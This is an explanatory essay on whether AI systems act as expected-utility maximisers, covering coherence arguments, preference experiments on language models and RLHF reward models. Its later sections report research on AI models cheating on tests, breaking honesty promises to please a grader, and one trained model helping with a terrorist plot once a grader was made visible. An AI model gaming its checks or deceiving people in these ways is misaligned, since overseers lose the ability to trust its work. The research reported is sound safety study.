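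*Are AIs Homo Economicus?* (Hanson, 2008) replied to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's complaint that economic analyses of future AI were full of opaque agents assumed to resemble humans. Hanson found this odd, because people usually complain that the agents in economic models aren't human enough. He wrote that economists need false assumptions to keep their models tractable, so unless they have a reason to be more realistic, they assume that people are identical, live forever, know everything and make no mistakes. To a first approximation, he argued, economists can't tell whether the agents in their models are humans or AIs. He also listed things AIs might do that people can't, such as copying themselves, saving backups and revealing the contents of their minds to prove their honesty.

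An assumption that is false of people can also be false of machines. Some economic models assume that agents live forever, for example, but an owner might delete a program after one job.

In 2015 the computer scientists David Parkes and Michael Wellman described the aim of AI research as building "a synthetic homo economicus", which they named *machina economicus*. Naudé (2023) quotes them in *Artificial Intelligence and the Economics of Decision-Making* and agrees that AI systems, despite their own computational limits, may resemble the economist's ideal more closely than people do.

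### Building a maximiser and predicting one

Parkes and Wellman were describing a goal for engineers. An engineer can build a maximiser by writing down a utility function and a procedure for finding the highest-scoring option. Suppose a program orders umbrellas for a shop that buys them at 4 and sells them at 10. Customers will want either 10 or 20 umbrellas, with equal probability, and unsold ones are worthless. Each umbrella beyond the tenth has an even chance of selling, so it brings in 5 on average and costs 4. The program therefore orders 20. If the wholesale price rises to 6, it will order 10, and anyone who has read the code can predict this.

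Naudé argues that expected utility theory restricts AI systems to "small worlds", narrow applications like the umbrella shop. The engineer there can list everything that might happen and assign each outcome a value, which she could hardly do for a general-purpose assistant.

Agents built on language models work in much wider settings, but nobody wrote them a utility function in this way. Developers train a neural network by adjusting its internal numbers until it scores well on some measure. Naudé lists such measures among AI's equivalents of a utility function, but a network trained to score well on a measure may not pursue that measure itself. For example, a network trained to label photographs with as few mistakes as possible doesn't try to obtain easier photographs, although that would reduce its mistakes.

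Describing a trained network as if it maximised utility may still work. Naudé reports that researchers who modelled 200 image-labelling networks as utility maximisers, with a cost for acquiring information, could predict the networks' performance with over 94% accuracy. But the prediction that future agents will behave like maximisers, whatever their design, needs a separate argument.

Omohundro (2008) argued that self-improving systems would tend to clarify their goals, represent them as utility functions and try to behave like rational economic agents, unless someone explicitly counteracted these tendencies. The text of his talk, *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (Self-Aware Systems, 2009), uses the example of a program that plays both chess and checkers and has to decide how to weigh one against the other.

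The program would benefit from a fixed weight. Suppose it plays both games every day and divides its computing time between them. On Monday it moves some time from checkers to chess, which raises its chance of winning at chess by 1 percentage point and lowers its chance at checkers by 3. On Tuesday it does the opposite, gaining 1 point at checkers and losing 3 at chess. It is now worse at both games than when it started. Any fixed weight would have ruled out at least one of these moves.

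### The coherence argument

Researchers call reasoning of this kind a coherence argument. Its general form is:

1. If an agent's preferences break the axioms of expected utility, someone can offer it a series of trades that leaves it worse off by its own standards.
2. Capable agents will avoid such losses, because developers will correct the fault or because competition will favour agents that don't have it.
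3. So capable agents will satisfy the axioms.
4. By von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, they will therefore behave as though maximising expected utility.

The money pump is the standard support for the opening premise. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* imagines someone who prefers an apple to a pear, a pear to a quince, and a quince to an apple. Suppose an agent with these tastes has an apple and 10 in cash, and will pay a fee of 1 to swap its fruit for one it prefers:

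| Trade | Fruit afterwards | Cash afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | Apple | 10 |
| Apple for quince | Quince | 9 |
| Quince for pear | Pear | 8 |
| Pear for apple | Apple | 7 |

The agent has paid 3 to get back the apple it started with. After ten trades, it has a quince and no money. An agent that ranked the three fruits in any consistent order would pay for at most two trades.

*Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction to the field for mathematicians, suggests that competition may gradually select for agents that look like maximisers, even if nobody designed them that way. As with firms, this depends on whether the losses from failing to maximise are big enough to drive anyone out of the market. The fruit agent loses money only if someone offers it these particular trades and it fails to notice the pattern, so its developer might reasonably spend her time on faults that cost more.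 *Math for AI safety* also describes the classical picture's assumption of unlimited computing power as a serious drawback.

A related argument concerns beliefs. Suppose an agent assigns a 60% chance to rain and a 60% chance to dry weather. It will pay 60 for a ticket worth 100 if it rains, and another 60 for a ticket worth 100 if it stays dry. It has then spent 120 and will collect 100 whatever the weather. Philosophers call this a Dutch book. A commenter on *What are we assuming about utility functions?*, an essay on AI safety, prefers such arguments to von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, which takes the probabilities as given and so can't explain why an agent would use probabilities at all. But a Dutch book only gives an agent a reason to make its probabilities consistent, and an agent with consistent probabilities could still prefer the three fruits in a circle.

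The philosopher Adam Bales rejects the coherence argument. According to Riley Harris's summary of his paper, Bales denies that AI will necessarily avoid exploitation, that avoiding it means maximising expected utility, and that we could predict what a maximiser would do.

An agent that breaks the continuity axiom doesn't maximise expected utility, but it might still avoid exploitation. For example, it might pay $1 to remove a one-in-a-million chance of some disaster, or even a one-in-a-trillion chance. This may be a poor use of money, but it isn't a sure loss, because the disaster might otherwise have happened.

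### Preferences with gaps

Completeness, the axiom that an agent can compare any two options, has caused more argument. In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley argued in *There are no coherence theorems* that no theorem shows that agents must either maximise expected utility or risk giving something up for nothing. Von Neumann and Morgenstern did not prove that agents will satisfy their axioms, or that agents that violate them will be harmed. Money-pump arguments might show such harm, but they rely on further assumptions about how the agent behaves.

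Suppose a program that books travel for its owner has no preference between a cheap flight that lands at midnight and an expensive one that lands at noon. The program may be indifferent, in which case a small discount on the midnight flight would make it prefer that flight. But it may instead be unable to rank the two flights, in which case it would still have no preference after the discount. The completeness axiom rules out this second possibility.

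A gap in the program's preferences seems to make it exploitable. Someone could persuade it to swap its midnight flight for the noon one, and later to swap back for 1 more than the midnight flight originally cost. Neither swap goes against its preferences, but together they leave it with the same flight at a higher price.

Thornley proposes a rule that the agent should never take an option worse than one it has already turned down. The program gave up the midnight flight at the original price, so it refuses the same flight at the higher price and keeps the noon one. The rule doesn't require it to choose anything it likes less, because it has no preference between the two flights now on offer. Thornley argues that this protects an agent from every money pump that exploits gaps in its preferences, provided those preferences don't run in a circle and the agent can foresee both the offers and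 its own later choices. If it can't foresee them, its losses may come from ignorance rather than its preferences. He adds that the philosopher Johan Gustafsson's money pumps for the other axioms all assume completeness, so they don't work against an agent with gaps either.

Some readers replied that completeness seems reasonable to expect, and asked for a concrete, useful system that lacks it. One example might be a program that shops for a couple and makes only swaps that help at least one of them and harm neither. No series of these swaps can bring the program back to where it started, because each swap leaves someone better off and no one worse off.

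This program has a different weakness. On Monday it turns down a deal that would cost the wife 1 and save the husband 100. On Tuesday it turns down one that would cost him 1 and save her 100. The husband and wife would each have been 99 better off if it had accepted both. A rival program that gave their interests equal weight would have accepted both deals, so customers might prefer it even though nobody has exploited the first program. The first program could have taken the two deals as a package if it had known about both on Monday. Gaps in an agent's preferences therefore do the most harm when it doesn't know what choices it will face later.

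There may also be good reasons to build agents with incomplete preferences. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) models people as having several competing utility functions, so one option may be better by one standard and worse by another. Such a person first rules out any option that another beats, then picks among the rest by some secondary criterion, often partly at random. If the owner of the travel program picks the noon flight, she may not have ranked it above the midnight one, but a program with complete preferences would have to rank the two.

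### Utility functions that fit anything

In 2018 the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah raised an objection that would apply even if every capable agent satisfied the axioms. The axioms don't specify what counts as an outcome. If an outcome can be a whole history of the world, any behaviour maximises some utility function, because we can assign a utility of 1 to every history in which the agent does what it actually does and 0 to all others.

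If a utility function can depend on how an outcome came about, even a robot that twitches at random maximises one. So does the agent that paid 3 to get its own apple back, because having an apple after three trades is a different outcome from having kept it all along, and the agent may like trading. AI Impacts concludes that coherence is consistent with any behaviour. Hodgson made a similar complaint about economics, and the usual reply is that economists test a narrower claim.

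Some defenders of the coherence argument also make a narrower prediction, that a simple utility function over states of the world will describe what capable agents do. For example, a good chess program prefers winning to drawing and drawing to losing. This short description lets us predict that the program will take an undefended queen in a position nobody has seen before, unless the queen is bait. By contrast, the twitching robot's utility function is as long as the list of its twitches and doesn't help us predict the next one.

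This version of the claim could turn out to be false, so it has some content, but it is hard to decide which utility functions to allow. A participant in the discussion of *What are we assuming about utility functions?* tries several restrictions and finds a problem with each. We can't require utility functions to be simple, because human values are complicated. We can't require them to depend only on states of the world, because people care about history and would prevent past suffering if they could. We also can't require that humans be able to understand them, because an AI that developed the values of an octopus might have goals we couldn't understand.

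Rules of conduct are also a problem for the narrower claim. Suppose a sales program never lies, even when a lie would produce the same sale slightly faster. A utility function that counts only sales and time would wrongly predict that it lies. One that covers the whole history can include the rule, but then we need some other reason to expect that rule over another.

In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) replied to Shah that coherence still pushes agents towards pursuing goals. She defines pursuing goals as consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. For example, a robot that twitches but also slightly prefers to have a full battery would do better by its own standards if it twitched less, because twitching uses power. If it can change its own behaviour, it has a reason to do so. A robot with no preferences about anything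 except its twitches has no such reason. Grace's reply therefore works best for agents that already care about outcomes to some extent.

### What training rewards

The argument resumed in 2026, with more attention to how developers train agents. Defenders of coherence said that training based on graded results would eliminate Shah's strange utility functions. Suppose a delivery robot earns 10 for each parcel and loses 1 for each step. It earns 6 if it goes straight to the door in four steps, but only 2 if it walks round the block first and takes eight. Training strengthens whichever behaviour earned more, so the robot would probably stop walking round the block, even though some utility function over histories would make the detour look rational.

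Critics accepted that this was a legitimate argument but said it combined two claims that people often confuse. Coherence arguments describe how an agent will behave if it cares about outcomes. Whether it will care depends on what companies reward, which can't be derived from a theorem.

One critic imagined a school class with a pretend stock market. The pupils don't care how much fake money they end up with, but they love making the prices show funny numbers, so they pass up many easy profits. A defender replied that such pupils would soon run out of money, after which players with consistent strategies would dominate the market. This is true if at least one pupil wants the money and the teacher doesn't hand out more.

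Training on results seems a better reason to expect consistent agents than any of the theorems, but it may not make them consistent far beyond the situations it covers. The delivery robot learns not to waste steps, but if it never had to choose between a late parcel and a damaged one, nothing in its training has made those choices consistent.

Developers can reward conduct as well as results. If the robot loses 100 points whenever it crosses someone's garden, it will learn to go round, however late the parcel is. It may maximise its score very well, but someone who assumed that it maximised only delivery speed would expect it to cut through the garden. Companies have a commercial reason to train agents this way, because few customers want an agent that will do anything to finish a job.

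### Four separate hypotheses

People who argue about whether agents maximise utility are often arguing about different agents. *What are we assuming about utility functions?* separates four hypotheses:

- The AGI utility hypothesis is that the first artificial general intelligence, an AI about as capable as people across most tasks, will behave as if it is maximising some utility function.
- The ASI utility hypothesis is that AI will behave more and more like this as it improves well beyond human level.
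- The human utility hypothesis is that utility functions are often a useful model of people's preferences for AI safety research, even though people don't always fit them.
- The coherent extrapolated volition hypothesis is that, for any given person, there is some utility function that her values would converge to if she had enough time and resources to reflect.

The case for modelling future AI as a maximiser is separate from the case for modelling people that way. If psychologists discovered that everyone satisfies the axioms perfectly, that would be little evidence that a robot that learned only from delivering parcels does too. A superhuman trading program might also satisfy the axioms even if all of its customers had cyclic preferences, such as preferring apples to bananas, bananas to cherries, and cherries to apples.

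The essay's main argument for the human hypothesis is that economics relies on utility functions. One participant in the discussion replies that economists were really convinced by tractability and by envy of physics. If so, their long use of these models is weak evidence about people. But that wouldn't weaken the coherence argument about machines, which doesn't depend on economists' habits. A model that predicts shoppers well also gives us no reason to think that a future AI will have complete preferences.

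Another participant defends expected utility as an account of what people could consistently value on reflection, not of what they do. On this view, it doesn't matter much that prospect theory fits experiments better, because nobody has a comparable argument that people would want to choose as prospect theory describes. This defends the hypothesis about extrapolated volition, but reflection may not tell people which consistent ranking is right. Someone who notices that her preferences among three fruits are circular can make them consistent by reversing any one of the three preferences, and each reversal gives a different ranking.

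Facts about people are still relevant to machines in some ways. The essay notes that people pursue goals fairly well while only partly satisfying the axioms. It suggests that the first human-level AI might be similar, and that the pressure towards consistency would grow as systems become more capable. People's inconsistencies also matter if developers train an AI to imitate people. A language model, for example, learns from human writing and could pick up the tendency to choose inconsistently.

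## Do language models behave like utility maximisers?

Researchers can find out how consistently a language model chooses by asking it the kinds of question they ask people. They mostly use three methods:

- In a forced choice, the model has to pick one of two outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or receiving a horse. Many such answers show whether its choices run in circles.
- In a budget task, it divides points between two goods whose prices change from round to round. Researchers check the answers against GARP, the rule against contradictory purchases.
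- In a lottery question, it compares a gamble with other outcomes, which shows whether it weights utilities by their probabilities, as expected utility requires.

A language model usually has nothing at stake in these experiments. The Dutch adults who divided points between two accounts could win real money, but a model that chooses between goods doesn't receive the one it picks. Most of the experiments therefore record stated preferences, which may differ from what the model does when it carries out a task.

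### Fitted utility functions and internal goals

A utility function that fits a model's answers doesn't show how the model arrives at them, and the same is true of people. Suppose a model answers every question by predicting what a typical writer would say. Most writers would rather have a flat in New York than a horse, and a horse than a kayak, so a utility function would fit the answers well. But that function might not predict what the same model would do when managing someone's inbox, where it might delete an email offering a free flat.

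A language model has an internal goal only if something inside the network represents an outcome and pushes behaviour towards it in many different situations. A utility function fitted to one kind of answer would be better evidence of such a goal if it also predicted another kind of behaviour. The evidence would be stronger still if altering the part of the network that seems to encode the goal changed the behaviour to match.

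### From budget tasks to 500 outcomes

*The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* reports an early test of GPT-3.5-Turbo, the model that powered ChatGPT in 2023. Researchers gave it sets of 25 budget tasks like those in the Dutch study. Depending on the version, the two goods were risky assets, payments now and in a month, payments to itself and to a stranger, or meat and tomatoes. The researchers ran each version 100 times and gave the same tasks to 347 Americans. GPT's choices were more consistent than people's in all four versions.

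GPT's consistency dropped significantly when the researchers changed how they presented the tasks. It scored lower when they reworded the prices without changing the available options, for example by saying that one unit costs half a point instead of saying that one point buys two units. It also scored lower when they offered 11 ready-made options instead of a free choice. The researchers had told GPT to act as "a human decision maker", so even its consistent answers may reflect how it portrays people.

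In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) ran a much broader test. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, ranging from "You receive a kayak" to an asteroid devastating the Earth, and asked 23 language models which of two they would prefer. The models could answer only "A" or "B". There are 124,750 possible pairs, so the researchers used earlier answers to choose which to ask about next.

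They fitted a utility function to each model's answers as follows:

1. Ask about a pair several times, in both orders, and record how often the model picks each outcome.
2. Give each outcome a bell-shaped distribution of utilities, with a mean μ and a variance σ², instead of a single number. The model is then supposed to draw a utility for each outcome and pick the higher one.
3. Choose the means and variances that best match the recorded answers.
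4. Test them on pairs left out of the fitting.

Under these assumptions, the probability that the model picks x over y is

Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. Suppose the kayak has a mean of 0, the horse 1 and the flat 2, each with a variance of 0.5. The model should then pick the horse over the kayak 84% of the time, the flat over the horse 84% of the time, and the flat over the kayak 98% of the time. If it usually picked the kayak over the flat, no choice of means and variances could match all three results.

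The fit improved with scale, which Mazeika and colleagues mostly measured by a model's score on a general-knowledge test. Larger models gave more decisive answers, and the fitted utilities predicted their remaining choices more accurately. Among the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes formed a circle, compared with the 25% expected if each answer were a coin toss.

Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at its expected utility. For example, a model that assigns a utility of 2 to receiving 100 dollars and 0 to receiving nothing should assign a utility of 1 to a 50% chance of each. The same was true when the models had to estimate the odds themselves, for example by judging how likely each candidate was to win an election.

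These results cover only answers of "A" or "B". Mazeika and colleagues also asked open questions, such as which painting from a particular museum a model would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility just over 60% of the time. Picking at random from a long list of paintings would do far worse, but a strict maximiser would always name that option.

The researchers also used linear probes, which are simple formulas that estimate a quantity from a network's internal numbers. In larger models, the probes could recover the utilities almost as well as the researchers' original fitting method. This suggests that the networks contain information about the utilities, but it doesn't show that they use it to choose. Removing that information might leave their choices unchanged.

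A single network can also produce very different utility functions. When Mazeika and colleagues told a model to answer as various American politicians, its utilities as Bernie Sanders correlated at 0.98 with those as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, but at only 0.13 with those as Donald Trump. The fitted function therefore describes the model in a particular role and may not fit its answers under a different instruction.

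### Preferences that depend on the question

In the most widely discussed part of *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues estimated that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. To get such figures, they assumed that the utility of saving N people from a country is a·ln(N) + b, with a and b fitted separately for each country. This curve usually fitted well, and they left out cases where it didn't.

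The curve can turn small differences in utility into large exchange rates. Suppose a is 0.2 for two countries and their values of b differ by 0.46. Ten people from one country are then worth one from the other, because 0.2 × ln(10) is about 0.46. If a were 0.5, the same difference would give a rate of only 2.5 to 1. A model whose choices depend little on the number of lives can therefore seem to have an extreme bias between countries.

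In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested whether GPT-4o's ranking of lives from different countries depended on the model having to choose between them. They asked it to compare lives from 11 countries and let it say how strongly it preferred one option. Without a neutral answer, GPT-4o favoured some countries over others, as in the earlier study. When they added "No preference", it chose that option in every comparison.

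Other tests of five leading models showed similar instability. Reversing the order of the answers to a survey question, or asking for a number instead of words, often changed a model's opinions by more than countries typically differ. In another test, the models judged cover letters rewritten to express different cultural values. Their judgements changed when they had to give reasons first, and in some cases when they were asked to play a career coach instead of a hiring manager.

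Some of these inconsistencies resemble human ones. People judge two options differently depending on whether they see them side by side or separately, and the models' ratings of cover letters changed in the same kind of test.

Mazeika and colleagues found another human-like pattern in choices between 1,000 dollars now and a different sum later. GPT-4o's answers closely fitted a hyperbolic discount curve, in which each further month of delay matters less than the one before. An exponential curve fitted them poorly. Hyperbolic curves also fitted better as models became more capable.

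An agent with such a curve can reverse its plans, which exponential discounting rules out. For example, suppose an agent divides the value of a reward t years away by 1 + 0.15t. It prefers 1,100 in six years (worth 579 to it now) to 1,000 in five (worth 571). Five years later, it values the 1,100 at only 957 and takes the 1,000. More capable models may therefore rank outcomes more consistently and still make plans they later abandon. The experiment recorded only choices made at one moment, so it didn't show whether the models would abandon their plans.

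### Why both kinds of result can hold

Mazeika and colleagues checked whether wording mattered. They translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, changed the labels "A" and "B", and embedded the questions in software code. The utilities of GPT-4o and its smaller version, GPT-4o-mini, remained highly correlated across these versions of the questions.

High correlations can hide changes in weak preferences. Suppose one wording gives five outcomes utilities of −10, 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 5, and another gives them −10, 0.2, 0.1, 0 and 5. The correlation is above 0.99 because the worst and best outcomes keep the same utilities, even though the order of the middle three is reversed. Similarly, a model may reliably prefer a flat to an asteroid strike but have no stable ranking of lives in different countries.

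The two studies also differ in how they treat indifference. When frontier models had no clear preference between two options, they sometimes gave the same letter whichever option came first. GPT-4o tended to answer "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet "B". Mazeika and colleagues averaged over both orders, so a model that always answers "A" counts as indifferent. This made the utility functions fit better, which suggests that giving the same letter in both orders often does indicate indifference.

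But averaging doesn't explain GPT-4o's lean towards some countries, because the lean persists whichever option comes first, so it is more than a habit of saying "A". It may be a weak tendency that shows up only when the model has to choose. The model may also have learned to answer "no preference" to sensitive questions. Mazeika and colleagues note that a model may deny favouring one country's people if asked directly. A hospital that wants to know whether GPT-4o would favour some patients would learn more by testing it on realistic patient records than by working out which survey is right.

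Neither forced choice nor a "No preference" option shows whether a model's preferences are complete. A model that can't rank two options must still answer "A" or "B" when those are the only answers allowed, and may answer "No preference" when it can, as an indifferent model would. A researcher could distinguish indifference from an inability to rank the options by making one of them slightly better, as with the discount on the midnight flight.

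### Longer tasks and more random errors

Picking a letter takes one step, but an agent that repairs software may take hundreds. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether models' mistakes on longer tasks look like the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal or like random failure. They had models attempt each task many times and split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

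Bias is how far the average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much the answers differ from each other. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always outputs 14 has a squared error of 16, all from bias. A model that outputs 6 half the time and 14 the other half has the same average squared error, but all from variance. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence", which is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second.

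The researchers tested Anthropic's Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their errors that was random. Harder questions take longer, but that didn't fully explain the result. When the researchers compared attempts at the same question, the longer attempts had more random errors even though they were about as accurate as the shorter ones.

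Larger models made fewer errors overall, but the random share of their error fell only on easy questions. On the hardest questions it stayed the same or rose, though that trend was noisy. A model can improve and still become less coherent in this sense. For example, if its squared bias falls from 16 to 1 and its variance from 4 to 2, its total error falls from 20 to 3, but the random share rises from 20% to 67%.

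This is compatible with the finding that larger models have more consistent preferences. A model might always rank working software above broken software and still fail at a long repair. To predict whether it will succeed, an economist would need to account for both its preferences and the mistakes that build up from step to step.

Averaging several attempts reduced the random errors. Instructing most of the models to reason for longer also reduced them, but only slightly. An agent can't use averaging to correct an action it has already taken, such as sending an email or deleting a file. Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a bad goal.

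The researchers' tasks may be poorly suited to detecting such a goal. They chose problems with clear right answers and thought that training had not significantly rewarded the wrong thing. They add that where it has, bias could dominate as models improve. Splitting errors into bias and variance could also miss a consistent aim that a model pursues by varied means. If a programming agent always tries to fool the tests but uses a different trick each time, its results may vary as much as those of a confused agent.

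### Does training teach models to seek reward?

A model trained by reinforcement learning might learn to pursue a high score instead of the task. The startup Gray Swan measured how often current AI agents cheat, for example by passing a check without doing the work. According to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated at a rate of 0.8% across 25 scenarios and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 4.1%, while several other companies' models exceeded 10%.

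A model that rarely cheats may still be pursuing reward. If it expects its grader, the automated process that scores its work, to penalise cheating, honest work is the best way to get a high score. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) changes what a model believes about its grader to tell whether the model is pursuing reward.

They began with harmless matters of style, such as whether a program builds a list with an explicit loop or a more compact expression:

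1. Write thousands of invented articles, memos and manuals which say that the grader likes compact expressions and users like loops.
2. Write a second set that says the opposite.
3. Train one copy of the model on each set.
4. Give both copies the same programming tasks and compare how often they use compact expressions.

If the first copy uses them 70% of the time and the second 40%, the model leans 30 percentage points towards the grader. Both sets have to mention users as well as the grader, because a model that tries to please users might otherwise assume that they like whatever the grader likes. Højmark and colleagues put the claims in training documents rather than in the task, because a model might recognise an explicit statement about the grader as a test. They also checked the method on models they had trained to please a known party, and it correctly identified the party.

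They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training. Later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leaders or the law, while their choices between those other parties changed comparatively little. In another test, the model had promised to be honest but could finish a programming task only by breaking its promise. It broke the promise at these rates:

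| Version of o3 | Grader said to reward finishing the task | Grader said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

A utility function fitted to the late version's choices would assign promises a low value under one belief and a high value under the other. A function that assigned value to the grader's approval would describe the choices under both beliefs fairly well. This is much better evidence of something like an internal goal than consistent answers about kayaks, because the researchers changed a belief and the model's behaviour changed with it. But it doesn't show whether the model pursues approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, and the tests covered only programming tasks.

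Højmark and colleagues suggest that training favours reward-seeking because working out what the grader wants is useful in many different tasks, unlike a trick for passing one kind of test. *Physics of RL* explores this with a simple mathematical model, in which more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a formal way to measure which pressures make a trait more common during training. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tests a related idea on small language models with the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how selection changes a population.

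Suppose half of a model's attempts at a task start by guessing what the grader checks. Those attempts succeed 80% of the time, and the others 60%. If training makes each kind of attempt more common in proportion to its success, the share that start with a guess rises to 57% after one round and 64% after two. This share would rise even if guessing didn't cause the success. If careful attempts happen to start with a guess more often, training that makes care more common will make guessing more common too.

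The effect may depend on the model and its training. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to repeat the o3 experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, but did not find the effect. This was one person's course project, but it is a reason not to assume that all reinforcement learning produces reward-seekers.

Some evidence also comes from inside a network. Højmark and colleagues describe work by Anthropic on Claude Fable 5, in which researchers found internal signals related to the grader. Weakening those signals changed the model's behaviour and reduced the reward it earned during training, an effect that a probe alone could not have shown.

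A model may also seek reward in some situations and not in others. *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes a version of Claude that Anthropic deliberately trained on badly designed tasks, many of which rewarded cheating. It cheated on graded tasks, but behaved no worse than the ordinary version on tests that had nothing to do with hacking or grading. For example, it refused to help with a terrorist plot. But the researchers could get it to help by telling it that it would be graded and making the grader clearly visible. We therefore can't predict what this model will do just from how it answers ethical questions, because its answers may change if it expects a grade.

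## What happens when AI systems learn from simplified models of human choice?

Language models are often trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which scores their answers using a model of people's choices. Developers can't ask a person to score every answer during training, so they pay people to compare a limited number of answers and fit a formula to the choices. This formula, called the reward model, then scores new answers, and training makes the language model more likely to produce answers with high scores.

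In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trace AI developers' assumptions about human choice to economists' theory of rational choice. Developers suppose that people have a utility function, roughly maximise it, and reveal it through their choices.

### The Bradley-Terry model

RLHF needs a rule that connects utility to choice. Strict maximisation would work badly, because raters sometimes contradict themselves and no utility function fits contradictory choices. The usual replacement is Boltzmann rationality, in which the probability that a rater chooses an option is proportional to exp(β × utility). β measures how reliably the rater chooses. When β is zero, she picks at random, and as it grows, she comes closer to always picking the option with the highest utility.

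Set β to 1, and call the utilities of two answers rA and rB. The two probabilities must add up to 1, so

P(A over B) = exp(rA) / (exp(rA) + exp(rB))

Dividing the top and bottom by exp(rA) gives

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

This is the Bradley-Terry model, named after two statisticians who published it in 1952. Economists use the same formula, which they call the logit model, for choices such as whether to commute by car or by train. If the two answers have equal rewards, a rater picks each half the time. She picks A 73% of the time if its reward is higher by 1, and 88% of the time if it is higher by 2.

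The formula is very easy to fit. The developer looks for the rewards that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If each answer has its own reward, the logarithm of that probability has a single peak, which a computer can find by adjusting the rewards in steps that raise the probability. For example, when a rater picks A and the formula gave A a 73% chance, the computer widens the gap between the rewards for A and B in proportion to the remaining 27%. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this process as logistic regression on reward differences, and logistic regression is one of the most familiar methods in statistics. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats the process as the standard way to build a reward model.

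Boltzmann rationality is simple partly because of a doubtful assumption that the odds between two options don't depend on what else is available. Suppose someone is equally likely to choose a long answer or a short one, and we add a near-copy of the long answer. The formula now gives each of the three answers a one-third chance, so the chance of choosing a long answer rises to two thirds. A real person would probably still pick the short one about half the time.

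Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that the formula can also be defended on grounds other than ease of fitting. For example, it can describe an agent that must spend energy to find out which option is best.

### When raters want different things

A reward model usually gives each answer one score, although many people with different tastes supplied the comparisons. Suppose the raters fall into two groups, and everyone always picks the answer she prefers:

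| Raters | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1 | 0 |
| 40% | 0 | 5 |
| Average | 0.6 | 2.0 |

A wins 60% of the comparisons. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, this means exp(rA − rB) = 0.6/0.4, so A's reward is higher than B's by ln(1.5), or about 0.41. Training on this reward pushes the language model towards A, although B is worth more than three times as much on average.

Collecting more comparisons wouldn't help. If the minority valued B at 0.5 instead of 5, A would have the higher average, but every rater would make the same choices. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves more generally that, even with unlimited comparisons, no method based only on which option each anonymous rater prefers can always rank the options by average utility.

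They give the example of a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. RLHF therefore teaches the chatbot to mention the grants less. This saves most users a little time, but a poorer student could lose her college place as a result.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that when raters compare every pair equally often, the fitted rewards rank options by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by the average share of its comparisons it wins. This can produce strange results even when the majority is right:

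| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to 60% of raters | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Value to 40% of raters | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Average value | 6 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| Comparisons won | 60% | 70% | 20% |

Most raters prefer A to B, and A has by far the highest average value. But the reward model ranks B first, because everyone prefers B to C. If the majority falsely claimed to prefer C to B, B would win only 40% of its comparisons and A would come first.

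RLHF doesn't always go wrong in this way. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that if differences between raters act like random noise of the same kind for every option, the fitted ranking matches average utility. This error arises when one group cares far more than others about particular options, as low-income students do about grants.

Average utility is also a debatable target, because adding up different people's utilities requires a way to compare their arbitrary scales. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

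### How much do comparisons lose?

Real raters who care a lot about a choice pick their favourite answer almost every time, but those who barely care often pick the other one, so a rater's inconsistency can indicate how strong her preference is. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, asked how much this information helps. They assumed that each rater follows the Bradley-Terry model with her own utilities, which lie between 0 and 1.

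They measured the loss by distortion, which is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method delivers, in the worst case. If each rater makes one comparison, then with enough possible answers no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + exp(−β)) / (1 − exp(−β))

With β at 5, someone who values one answer at 1 and another at 0 picks the better one 99% of the time. The formula then gives about 2.5, so no method can guarantee more than about 40% of the best possible average.

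To see where the loss comes from, suppose 20% of raters value A at 1 and B at 0, and the other 80% value A at 0 and B at 0.1. The minority picks A 99% of the time, and the majority picks B 62% of the time. Overall, A wins almost exactly half the comparisons, even though its average value is 0.2 and B's is 0.08. The minority's preference is ten times as strong as the majority's, but it shifts a rater's choices only about four times as far from 50:50, because nobody can pick an answer more than 100% of the time. If there are many answers like B and only one like A, a method that can't distinguish A from the others will usually choose one like B.

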